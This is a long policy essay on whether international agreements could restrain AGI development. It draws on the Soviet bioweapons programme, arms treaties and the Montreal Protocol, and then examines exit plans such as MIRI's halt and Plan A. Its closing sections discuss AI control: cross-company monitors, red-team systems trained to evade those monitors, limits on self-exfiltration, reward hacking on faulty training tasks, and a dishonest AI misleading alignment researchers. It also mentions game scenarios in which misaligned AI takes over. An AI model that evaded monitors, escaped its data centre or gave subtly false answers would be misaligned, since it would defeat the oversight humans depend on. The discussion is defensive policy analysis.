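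The exposure led American and European governments to pay for converting the Biopreparat and agriculture ministry sites to civilian work, which gave them access and good reason to believe that the conversion was real. Most of the known sites were therefore no longer secret a few years after Yeltsin's admission, but foreigners have still not been inside the three main military ones. Leitenberg also finds that virtually no weapons or expertise spread from the programme to other countries.

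### Russia and the verification talks in 2026

After Vladimir Putin took over from Yeltsin at the end of 1999, Russia withdrew the admission. It now officially says that the Soviet programme was purely defensive. In its yearly declarations to the other parties, it reports that it has "nothing new to declare" about its biodefence research.

The U.S. State Department (2025) concluded in its April compliance report that Russia still has an offensive biological weapons programme and is violating the Convention. It believes Russia absorbed the Soviet programme and never dismantled it. Its public evidence includes expensive renovations at a military institute in Sergiyev Posad that once worked on weapons, Russia's misleading declarations, and a law that makes it a crime to disclose information about the Soviet programme. This evidence shows that Russia is hiding its past and maintaining its laboratories,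 but not what the laboratories now do. The report refers to further evidence that remains secret. American and Russian officials did not discuss the matter in 2024.

Russia has also accused Ukraine of breaking the Convention. Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026) reports that the Russian defence ministry cited newly released American documents as further evidence. According to the ministry, they include a map of Ukrainian laboratories that studied dangerous diseases. The Convention allows such studies for peaceful purposes, so the map alone does not prove a violation. But no inspectorate exists that could visit the laboratories and clear them, just as none could visit Sergiyev Posad.

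After a death in Siberia in 2026, the United States still had to rely on Russia's willingness to answer questions, as it had in 1980 after Sverdlovsk. Political Wire's *U.S. Escalates Pressure On Russia Over Siberia Lab Death* (2026) quotes a newspaper report that a worker from a plague research centre had died and that Russia had told the United States very little about it. *State Department requests additional information from Moscow on plague* (Knox, 2026) reports that the State Department formally asked for more. Ordinary medical research could explain the death, and nobody has shown a link to weapons.

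Governments negotiated in the 1990s to add inspections to the Convention, but the United States rejected the draft protocol in 2001. It argued that the inspections would fail to catch cheats and would expose American military and commercial secrets. Some experts have since concluded that real verification is impossible. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) explains that the same equipment can make medicines or weapons, so an observer often cannot tell which a laboratory is meant to make.

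President Trump unexpectedly revived the subject in September 2025, when he told the United Nations that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Convention with an AI verification system. Russia called the idea "brilliant". The Trench's *A very thin gruel indeed* found no official text of the proposal and suggested that other parts of the American government might not have approved it. By December, Fluegel saw no sign of further action. AI might help by searching public records for signs of a hidden programme, but Fluegel knows of no expert who thinks it could solve the problem alone.

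A working group that the parties set up in 2022 is closer to a result, though it missed its goal of finishing in 2025. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports by an observer, describes delegates disagreeing in August 2026 over sanctions, funding and whether verification could ever be legally binding. The group decides by consensus, and Russia and Iran had objected at recent sessions. Its final session begins on 7 December 2026.

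By the end of the August session, delegates had agreed at least informally on 93.5 percent of the text. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) also reports a warning from Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, that without agreement in December "the whole process risks imploding". Even if the group succeeds, inspections will not begin, because the draft would set up another group to discuss what a verification system might look like, 54 years after the Convention was signed.

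### How much of this applies to AI

The Soviet case is limited evidence about an AGI agreement, because it shows what one government did under a treaty with no inspections, and most serious proposals for an AGI agreement include many. The case is more relevant to the military bases that AI inspectors would find hardest to enter. Russia opened civilian sites when foreign governments paid to convert them, but refused to open military ones even after admitting that it had broken the treaty.

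Most parties to the Convention also seem to have kept their promise. It had 186 parties at the end of 2024. The U.S. State Department accused two of them, Russia and North Korea, of violations and raised concerns about only two others, China and Iran. CBW Events argues that the Convention deserves much of the credit for keeping biological weapons from becoming widespread. The State Department's count is imperfect because it comes from one government, which did not assess itself and had greatly underestimated the Soviet programme. South Africa also ran a secret programme in the 1980s while it was a party. But there is no sign of dozens of hidden arsenals, and many governments probably never wanted one.

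A low rate of cheating is less reassuring when more parties could do serious damage by cheating. If each of 186 parties had an independent 1 percent chance of running a secret programme, there would be an 85 percent chance that at least one did. With five parties, the chance would be about 5 percent. The number of parties able to build AGI would rise as costs fell. The known violators of the Convention also included the Soviet Union, one of its two most powerful members, so a low average rate of cheating may be a poor guide to how the United States and China would behave under an AGI agreement.

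The Soviet Union gained very little from its programme, which is another reason for optimism. It never used the weapons in a war, and according to Leitenberg it had no means of delivering them to the American mainland outside Alaska. Zilinskas points out that a secret weapon also cannot deter anyone. Other countries were therefore unharmed by a violation that lasted at least 17 years. People in Sverdlovsk did die, but because of an accident rather than a decision to use a weapon.

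The biggest difference with AI is that secrecy would limit its usefulness much less. A government could use a secret AGI for research, computer attacks or building a better AGI without revealing that it existed. If the main danger is that the system escapes its builders' control, a single accident could be as bad as deliberate use. The 14-year delay in learning about Biopreparat did not lead to global catastrophe, but it is longer than the illustrative 11-year margin given earlier for a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips.

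An AI project might also have far fewer people who could reveal it. If Biopreparat employed an average of 15,000 people over the fifteen years before Pasechnik left, it had one defector per 225,000 person-years of work. At that rate, a secret AI project with a staff of 500 would run for 450 years, on average, before anyone defected. One case is a very weak basis for a rate, and AI researchers in a more open country would surely come forward more often, since Soviet citizens could rarely travel abroad. The rewards and asylum that Scher proposes for informants would help too. But for a project of 500 people to produce an informant within two years, its staff would have to be more than 200 times as likely to come forward as Biopreparat's were.

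## Whether shared fear keeps parties in an agreement

Many people in the Soviet weapons programme believed that the Americans were cheating too, which gave them a reason to carry on. A government deciding whether to keep to an AI agreement would likewise consider what its rival was doing, as well as how dangerous AGI is. For persuasion to work, each government would therefore have to believe that AGI is dangerous and that the others are complying, and keep believing both through elections, successions and crises.

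### When a party holds back

Suppose that two countries could each build AGI. A country that builds expects to gain G, but there is a probability p that its AI causes a catastrophe, which would cost each country L. If the country is sure that its rival is not building, it does best to hold back when the expected loss pL is greater than G, that is, when

p > G/L

If G is 10 and L is 100, the country holds back as long as it thinks the chance of catastrophe is above 10 percent.

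Now suppose the country thinks there is a probability q that its rival is building in secret, with the same chance p of catastrophe. It then faces a risk of qp even if it does nothing. If it builds as well, and the two projects fail independently of each other, the total risk is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − qp). Its own project therefore adds only

p(1 − qp)

This is less than p because a second catastrophe adds nothing to the first. The reduction is modest. If p is 20 percent and the rival is certain to be building, the country's own project adds 16 percentage points to the risk. But the projects probably wouldn't be independent. If both countries used similar methods, a flaw that made one AI turn against its builders would probably affect the other. In the extreme case, either both projects fail or neither does, and the country's own project adds only p(1 − q), which is zero if the rival is certain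 to build.

Suspicion also makes building more attractive, because a country that holds back while its rival builds might end up at the rival's mercy. Suppose avoiding this is worth another 10, so the gain from building is 10 + 10q. The table uses a 20 percent chance of catastrophe.

| Suspected chance that the rival is building | Gain from building | Added loss if the risks are independent | Added loss if the risks are fully shared |
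| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| 25% | 12.5 | 19 | 15 |
| 50% | 15 | 18 | 10 |
| 75% | 17.5 | 17 | 5 |
| 100% | 20 | 16 | 0 |

The country holds back as long as the added loss from building exceeds the gain. If the risks are independent, it holds back until it thinks its rival is more than 71 percent likely to be building. If the risks are fully shared, it stops holding back at 33 percent.

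With these numbers, two outcomes are stable. Both countries hold back if each trusts the other, and both build if each is sure that the other is building, although both would prefer that neither built. Game theorists call this an assurance game. If the risks are independent and the countries put the chance of catastrophe between about 5 and 10 percent, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each builds regardless of what the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. Below about 5 percent, both are better off if both build than if both hold back, so neither has a reason to want an agreement. Evidence about the danger can turn the dilemma into an assurance game, but the countries still need a reason to trust each other.

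A government must be much more convinced of the danger to hold back alone than to join a deal. If both governments could secretly run a very efficient algorithm, each would have to refuse while knowing that the other might not. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* called this a "significantly higher bar" than joining a deal. In the example with independent risks, the risk at which a government would hold back rises from 10 percent to about 28 percent. Above 72 percent, the formula again favours building, absurdly, because the rival's project is already likely to destroy everything. A government that frightened would probably try to stop its rival by force.

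The example also assumes that both countries think their projects are equally risky. A government might believe that AGI is very dangerous in its rival's hands but that its own engineers are careful. If it puts its own risk at 5 percent and its rival's at 40, building is worthwhile even when the rival is holding back, and each new warning about the rival strengthens the case for building. People who want governments to hold back therefore have to convince each one that its own project is dangerous. When several countries can build AGI, the agreement depends on the least worried of them.

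New leaders also have to share these beliefs. Suppose that over forty years each of two countries changes its leader six times, and each new leader has a 90 percent chance of being convinced enough to stay in. The chance that all twelve are convinced is 28 percent. If each leader's chance is 98 percent, it rises to 78 percent. A sceptical leader might still stay in a formal treaty because leaving would be politically damaging, so these figures probably understate the chance that both countries would stay in one.

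Leaders could also lose interest without changing their minds about the danger. Another commenter on *AI 2040* imagined an Indian company publishing a training method that makes its AI smoother to use and perhaps slightly smarter. The American AI institute is busy with complaints about bias and about a floating data centre that harms fish. By the time researchers find hints that the method makes AI systems more inclined to scheme, everyone has copied it, and the president is occupied with a war and a conference. Nobody in this scenario decides to break the agreement, and each step is too small to justify a confrontation.

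### Whether fear removes the reason to cheat

Commenters in the same discussion disagreed more sharply in 2026. One wanted governments to destroy much of the world's AI hardware and the factories that make it, and was not very worried about secret projects. The commenter thought that if there were enough political will to do that, neither the United States nor China would want to cheat, because both would be genuinely afraid of AI.

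A critic replied that each country can always gain power over the other by building an AI somewhat more capable than would be best for both. Countries that think AI is very dangerous will agree on a lower limit but still be tempted to exceed it. Another reply was that countries sometimes honour commitments even when breaking them would benefit them. The answer was that honour is a different reason from fear for keeping an agreement. On this view, fear determines how strict a limit countries want, while honour, collusion or transparency determines whether they keep to it.

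In a simple model, x is the capability of a country's best AI and y the capability of its rival's. The country gains bx from using its AI and a(x − y) from being ahead. It loses c(x² + y²)/2 through the shared risk, where c measures how dangerous the country thinks AI is. If both countries must keep to the same limit, neither is ahead, and the best limit for both is b/(2c). A country that could cheat undetected would choose a capability of (a + b)/c, more than twice the limit. Doubling c halves both levels, so the critic is right that fear lowers the limit but leaves a reason to exceed it.

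However, doubling c also halves the country's gain from cheating, which is (a + b/2)²/2c, while the penalty for getting caught does not shrink in the same way. The commenter who proposed destroying the hardware thought spies had a more than 70 percent chance of discovering a secret project, and that other countries would then very likely bomb it. Enough fear could make the remaining gain too small to justify that risk, so fear and enforcement work better together than either does alone.

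The model also assumes that the danger rises smoothly with capability. If AI were safe up to some level and almost certainly fatal above it, and everybody knew where that level was, no sane government would want to cross it, and the commenter's view would be nearly right. But nobody knows where such a level would be, and a government seeking an advantage would have a motive to believe the level was a little higher than its rivals thought.

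Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* describes how the temptation to break an agreement could grow while the agreement holds. The "tinder" is the accumulated stock of chips and banned software methods. According to Forethought, a project that used all the banned methods at once could have superintelligence within a week and a decisive advantage over everyone else. A government that feared this might build first to avoid being overpowered. In the two-country example, the harm from being left behind would grow every year, so less and less suspicion would be enough to start a race.

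Plan A responds to suspicion by trying to make trust unnecessary. According to Astral Codex Ten, the deal is supposed to benefit each side even if that side expects the other to cheat as much as it can. China has an extra reason to accept, because it is behind and an enforced tie would improve its position. The deal is less attractive to the United States, which would give up its lead.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, objects that such an arrangement only lets the two powers threaten each other with better information. The critic argues that real agreements between equals narrow what the parties can bargain about, as the World Trade Organization's dispute settlement system was meant to do. This reasonably describes what would make an agreement durable, but the WTO is a weak example. Its appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December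 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges.

### How earlier restraint ended

Several arms agreements have ended while their members could still build what the agreements limited. The table counts from the date each agreement took effect.

| Agreement | Years in force | Duration | Stated reason for the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Washington Naval Treaty | 1923–1936 | 13 years | Japan wanted the right to a navy as large as the American or British one |
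| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 1972–2002 | almost 30 years | The United States wanted defences against terrorists and hostile smaller states |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | 1988–2019 | 31 years | The United States accused Russia of fielding a banned missile |
| New START | 2011–2026 | 15 years | The treaty reached its time limit |
| Landmine ban, for five European members | from 2003–2013 to 2025–2026 | 13 to 22 years | The five wanted mines to defend themselves against Russia |

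The Washington treaty allowed Japan three tons of battleship for every five that Britain and the United States each had. Japanese naval officers resented this, and in December 1934 their government gave the required two years' notice of withdrawal. By then, Japan's designers were working on the Yamato class, battleships nearly twice the treaty's maximum size. The notice period gave the other navies a warning but also gave Japan two years to prepare.

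A change of US president ended the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had strictly limited defences against long-range missiles. The idea was that each side would feel less need for new missiles if the other could not shoot them down. President Clinton's government had called the treaty a cornerstone of strategic stability. George W. Bush, who succeeded him in 2001, thought that it belonged to the Cold War and gave six months' notice of withdrawal before the end of his first year. His government withdrew because it was worried about enemies other than Russia, not because of any Russian violation.

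Under the intermediate-range treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed a whole category of land-based missiles. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a forbidden cruise missile and left the treaty in 2019. Russia denied the charge and made accusations of its own. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build such missiles in large numbers. Suspicion of Russia and fear of China therefore both pushed the United States toward leaving.

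New START capped the long-range nuclear weapons that the United States and Russia could deploy. It permitted a single extension of up to five years, which the two countries used in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, citing American support for Ukraine. In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe the limits for one more year if the United States did the same, but the two governments had signed nothing when the treaty lapsed on 5 February 2026. No treaty has limited their nuclear arsenals since then.

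The landmine ban is the most discouraging case for people who rely on moral persuasion. Campaigners won it in 1997 by showing what mines do to civilians, and more than 160 countries joined. In spring 2025 Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states announced that they would leave, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. They feared an attack by Russia, which had never joined, more than they feared the mines. Finland had destroyed about a million mines under the ban, but mines are easy to make, so this did little to lengthen the time it would need to rearm.

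These cases include only agreements that ended, so they can't provide a failure rate. In most of them, a government's view of its rivals or of countries outside the agreement changed much more than its view of the weapon, which suggests that views of other countries are more fragile. An AI agreement would face the same problem whenever a confrontation over something else, such as Taiwan, made the United States and China fear each other more than they feared AGI.

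A defender of agreements could reply that thirty years would be longer than Plan A needs, that none of these endings led directly to a catastrophe, and that most of the governments that left gave proper notice. This reply is fair for an agreement with an exit, provided that every party's breakout time is longer than the notice it has to give.

### Bans that have lasted

The Montreal Protocol is the usual example of a successful agreement. It took effect in 1989 and restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once used in refrigerators and spray cans. Every country in the United Nations has joined, and members have phased out about 99 percent of the controlled chemicals. All the members could still make CFCs, since doing so requires only ordinary chemical plants.

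Fear of skin cancer helped get the agreement signed, but several other things made it easy to keep. Chemical companies could sell substitutes and expected to profit from them. Members restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that stayed outside, and richer members paid poorer ones to convert their factories. American officials had also estimated that cutting CFCs would be worth far more than it cost, even if the United States acted alone. In the terms of the two-country example, the United States had reason to hold back whatever it suspected about the others.

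A violation in China shows how much the substitutes and the monitoring mattered. In 2018 American scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising since about 2012. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, where some makers of insulating foam had gone back to CFC-11 because it was cheaper. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions soon fell. The foam makers had surely heard the warnings about the ozone layer, but kept using CFC-11 anyway. Scientists could catch them because CFCs mix into air that anybody can sample. A hidden data centre leaves no such trace, and by the time anyone noticed an AGI built there, it could be too late to crack down.

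No one has produced a confirmed human clone in the nearly thirty years since scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in February 1997, even though the rules against reproductive human cloning are much weaker. Dozens of countries prohibit it, but there is no binding worldwide treaty. The United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration against human cloning in 2005, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions.

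Moral agreement is the obvious explanation, since very few people defend cloning a child, but hardly anyone wants to clone one either. Infertile couples have other ways to have children, and no army or company would gain an advantage from a cloned baby who would take eighteen years to grow up. The procedure is also unreliable. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and it would be unethical to try that with human mothers.

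Two related cases help separate these explanations. Cloning has become a business where there are paying customers and fewer moral objections, and companies sell cloned dogs for about $50,000. Editing human embryos met almost as much disapproval as human cloning, yet the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had helped create gene-edited twins. He hoped to protect them from HIV and apparently expected fame. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Moral agreement restrained nearly all scientists, but it did not stop one who had the means and a strong enough motive.

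Substitutes therefore explain much of the Montreal Protocol's success, while low demand probably explains more of the cloning record than moral agreement does. The landmine withdrawals also suggest that demand matters more, because moral agreement held in Europe only until governments felt they needed the weapon. Demand for AGI is enormous, and companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to meet it. Limited AI systems could partly substitute for AGI, since they might deliver many of the medicines and much of the economic growth that people want from it, but they would not satisfy a government that wanted to dominate its rivals.

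AGI could still come to resemble CFCs if each government believed that its own AI would harm its own people, because holding back would then serve its interests whatever its rivals did. But any country could check the evidence about ozone with its own measurements while the damage was still small. With AGI, governments would have to become similarly confident from experiments on weaker systems, before the first catastrophe.

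### What persuasion has achieved on AI so far

By December 2026 the people who build AI had gone further in their public statements about its risks than the governments that could restrain them. In July employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that AI progress might soon outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. It had 1,134 signatories by 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later 1,171. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

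The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not ask for a slowdown or promise to stop anything. Their reasoning closely follows the two-country example, since they wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helps create common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. A public list of names can do this within the industry, where rivals can see who else is worried, but a government can learn much less from it about what another government is doing in secret.

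On 30 November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposing American legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that the law would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait of its own and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

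These written commitments are better evidence of belief than a signature because they require the company to give something up. But Anthropic made them on its own and can reverse them the same way. The company's share price rose by about 8 percent in early trading that day, so investors did not seem to regard the delay as a serious sacrifice, although share prices move for many reasons. A two-week delay also does little to reassure a competitor that fears being overtaken.

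Amodei takes the danger very seriously but still rejects a pause, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that AI can be built safely. In the terms of the example, he expects a large loss from being left behind, and a large gain and a low enough risk from a careful project. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible.

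The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz attacked the third reason in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), complaining that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, without really arguing for it. The complaint matters here because an agreement would have to hold among developers who each think their own methods are good enough.

The American government's main written response so far is an accord that President Trump and six AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The accord is voluntary and does not limit what the companies may build or how fast. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and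 police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The audits could help prepare for an international agreement, because a government that cannot inspect its own companies has little to offer a foreign inspector.

The United States and China have put little in writing. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that, after Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the White House announced that the two countries would set up a communication channel for AI incidents. They would also hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S.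 President Donald J. Trump* (2026) records Xi's view that the two sides can continue their dialogue, jointly prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. Xi's remarks on AI in that account do not mention the channel, but the White House did not announce it until the next day. Neither government promised in these statements to refrain from building anything.

The spoken record goes a little further but is harder to rely on. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how this would work. The commitment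 concerns how armies use AI, so either country could build AGI without breaking it.

The two presidents also do not appear to share the fear that an agreement would need. ChinaTechNews.com's *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that at Shenzhen he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control. Xi's words are more favorable to an agreement, but they are weak evidence of what he believes, because a country that is behind has an interest in rules that slow the country ahead.

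The 2024 talks in Geneva failed partly because the two governments wanted to discuss different things. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Levite's research institute, the United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent diplomats who hoped to loosen the export controls on chips. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that those controls were still in dispute after Shenzhen. Amodei wants the United States to keep them while it seeks China's cooperation on safety. The controls preserve the American lead, but they also give China reason to suspect that American talk of safety is meant to keep it behind.

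## What an agreement could lead to

Most threats to an agreement grow with time. Algorithms improve, hidden projects catch up, and leaders who don't believe the warnings replace those who did. A supporter can reply that restraint only has to last until its exit, the event after which nobody needs it. But it is hard to find an exit that will work and to keep the agreement alive until then, because the fastest exits rely on AI systems that nobody yet knows how to make trustworthy, and exits that avoid such systems could take decades.

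### A halt until researchers understand alignment

Scher, Barnett and two colleagues at MIRI set out the most cautious route in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which would rule out runs as large as those used for DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two 2025 models with public weights that took about four and five times that much compute. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and people could keep using existing models.

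The cap of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites roughly fits these limits. At 40 percent of full speed, 16 H100s would pass 10²² operations in under three weeks but need five years to reach 10²⁴. A small group could do some unapproved training but would have to link many such clusters to break the ban quickly.

The United States and China would run the agreement through an executive council that other powerful states could join. They would also have to make everyone else comply. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, it would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If both countries paused, they would probably gain a couple of years before the next developer caught up. Members would withhold chips and chipmaking machines from countries that stayed out, and could escalate to sanctions and finally to disrupting a dangerous project.

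The halt could last for decades. Its designers suggest several conditions for lifting it, but leave them open to debate. Alignment researchers should have years of success in solving problems, and experts should agree that the methods would work on superintelligence. Governments should have strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to build superintelligence. Leaders might also want answers to mass unemployment and the concentration of power.

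Scher and colleagues want governments to prepare for a long halt because nobody knows how hard alignment is. A five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially and still be too short, but leaders can end a long halt early if the research goes well. That is sensible, but the conditions for ending it may be very hard to meet. They also argue that the toughest alignment problems will probably appear only in very capable systems, when people could not recover from a mistake. Under the training limit, researchers could demonstrate success only on systems too weak to have those problems. They might then need a theory that could predict how a much stronger system would behave, and nobody knows how long finding one would take.

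The proposal's designers think it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but they write that keeping it for as long as necessary "may not be practical". They single out countries that never joined and secret projects run by member states as threats, and say it is hard to predict how well enforcement would work. Leaders could have to weigh the risk that a secret project builds superintelligence against the risk of cancelling the agreement and building it themselves. If they cancelled it, the halt would end without any of its conditions having been met.

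### Smarter researchers

Some supporters of a long halt want people to use the time to become more intelligent. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040*, one commenter suggested that people today may be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the Moon. If so, extra decades of ordinary research might achieve little. The commenter wanted to raise the whole population's IQ by 45 points (three standard deviations) and leave the decision about superintelligence to the wiser people who resulted. To show how much this could matter, the commenter argued that a population 45 points less intelligent than ours would probably never have noticed the danger.

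This exit is slow. A gene-editing researcher in the same discussion had once been hopeful about enhancing adults but now thought it would take big breakthroughs. The researcher thought changes to embryos were quite likely to work within a couple of decades. The children would need perhaps 25 more years to grow up and train, so the first enhanced researchers would start work about 45 years from now. One of the scenario's creators thought a 45-point rise across the population would take at least 40 years and was very unlikely even after 60, since most people would first have to stop finding the idea abhorrent. But a few hundred exceptional researchers might be enough, and that would not require everyone's approval.

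The scenario's creator also doubted that smarter people would be more careful, because many of those now racing to build AGI are very intelligent. The commenter expected most enhanced people to want to stop the few who raced. Even if most did, a few working in secret might find the very efficient algorithm that inspectors fear. Enhancement leaves the ability to build AGI in place and could increase it.

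### Plan A

Plan A is designed to reach its exit in about eleven years. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the United States and China had not made a deal. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the researchers behind the plan believe that people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready.

In the sequence Kokotajlo described to 80,000 Hours, the two countries make the deal in 2029 and stop AI development for about six months while they set up inspections. They then resume development under a capability limit that they raise together. Each government regulates its own companies, and there is no global regulator. Companies publish what happens in their training data centres, but not their customers' conversations, so that rivals, academics and foreign officials can look for dangerous work.

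In the scenario, AI matches the best human experts in nearly every profession by the mid-2030s, and the countries stop raising the limit. They keep building chips and running more copies of the AI, so the economy still grows, roughly doubling every year. By 2036 or 2037, only 8 percent of Americans have jobs, and a "citizens' dividend" paid from AI revenue supports everyone else.

Kokotajlo thinks AI at this level would be weak enough to control and strong enough to transform the economy and help with alignment research. If the research succeeds, people would hand some authority to AI in about 2040. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, explains that aligned AI systems would take over the "sovereignty layer" of government, which includes control of nuclear weapons, while human leaders continued to decide policy. If a president ordered a missile launch for no reason, an AI could refuse.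 AI could also stop people from breaking the deal. In the terms used earlier, the handover would replace restraint with prevention. If researchers haven't solved alignment by 2040, the plan allows the pause to continue, but the countries would have to maintain the deal for longer than its designers think is safe.

Alexander gives three reasons why waiting too long is dangerous:

1. The deal may fall apart. He cites the START treaties on nuclear weapons, which lasted a few decades, and the Iran deal, which barely lasted two years, and thinks an agreement that did nothing for fifty years would probably collapse.
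2. A secret project with the chips that inspectors missed could produce a decisive advantage after somewhat more than a decade.
3. Training keeps getting cheaper. Once a university's computers can train a dangerous AI, no country can check that the others are complying.

He adds a consideration that the plan's main text leaves out. AI might prevent nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other disasters, so each year of delay lowers the risk from AI but leaves people exposed to these other dangers. He thinks this is a reason to limit the delay to decades at most.

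Plan A would also keep adding to the stock of chips that Forethought calls tinder. In Kokotajlo's example, a country is a year from superintelligence in 2029 and perhaps a month from it in 2033. His remedy is "mutually assured compute destruction", under which each side can destroy the data centres that the other builds after the deal. The chips might need a regular code from the rival country to keep working. Or the United States could put its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China could put its own in Canada. Either side could then destroy the other's chips without bombing its cities.

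The critic who asked whether the AI Futures Project's plan was really a deal objects that a government might use the power to destroy chips for other purposes. China, for instance, might calculate that the American economy depended more on AI than its own did, so destroying both sides' chips would leave China ahead. Radar can detect missiles in the air, but only a panel of experts, who would disagree with each other, could judge whether a dangerous AI project had begun. This is a serious problem because the threat works only if both governments know what would trigger it.

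Plan A's creators put the chance that governments adopt it or something like it at between 5 and 20 percent. Kokotajlo has already changed his estimate, for reasons he explained on a Lawfare podcast. According to 80,000 Hours' summary of its interview with him, he sees a roughly 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even with Plan A in place. Together, these figures give a chance of between 4 and 17 percent that the world adopts the plan and avoids catastrophe, but he still thinks every alternative is worse.

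He thinks the most likely failure, especially in the first years, is that regulators will mistake a dangerous AI for a safe one and approve it. The group has also played about ten games that begin with the United States and China ready to make such a deal. These went better on average than its other games, but in roughly two of them the players restricted chips without monitoring their use and made little progress on alignment. Then a new American government ended the pause, and misaligned AI took over. In another game, alignment succeeded, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping. Such games can't establish probabilities, but they do show that players who want the plan to work can fail for reasons unrelated to secret projects.

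### Whether weaker AI can do the work

Plan A needs trustworthy AI to reach its exit, but the world needs an agreement only because nobody knows how to build such AI. Scher and colleagues at MIRI make this objection to any plan that automates alignment research. They argue that an early AGI may not be capable enough to solve alignment quickly, and that a more capable one would be more dangerous. People would also have to know either that the AI was honestly trying to help or that they could get useful work out of it if it wasn't, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could be confident of either. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes Nate Soares, also of MIRI, who expects people and AI systems working together to settle on wrong answers. Soares thinks that modern methods probably cannot produce a safe superintelligence, and that people would be unlikely to listen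 if told so.

Supporters of an approach called AI control reply that the first systems don't have to be trustworthy if people watch them closely enough. In Plan A, AI systems from several companies monitor everything another company's AI does and report anything suspicious to people. Testers train other systems to get past the monitors, and engineers fix each weakness this reveals. According to Astral Codex Ten, the data centres' connections to the outside would be so slow that an AI would need decades to copy itself out.

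With these defences in place, researchers would change how they train the systems, look inside them for signs of dishonesty, and repeat this until they had AI that was honest in every situation they could test. That AI would then help design a successor whose good behaviour people could prove, or nearly prove. Kokotajlo thinks a billion honest systems working at a hundred times human speed could plausibly manage this within a few years. He doubts that human researchers alone could do it in a decade.

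Extra time would clearly help with parts of this. Companies now train AI on some faulty programming tasks that it can pass only by cheating, which rewards cheating. A company that wasn't racing could find and remove these tasks. It could also keep using systems that write out their reasoning in words, even if a design whose reasoning was harder to read were five times as efficient.

Still, Kokotajlo accepts that control ultimately depends on human judgement. It should work well for tasks where an expert can recognise a good answer, such as repairing a security flaw, designing a device to monitor chips or checking a mathematical proof. Control is less convincing when people ask an AI whether a theory of alignment will still hold for a system much more intelligent than they are. A dishonest AI could give a subtly wrong answer, and people might not notice until they had built the system. Closely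 watched AI would therefore be more useful for strengthening an agreement than for ending the need for one.

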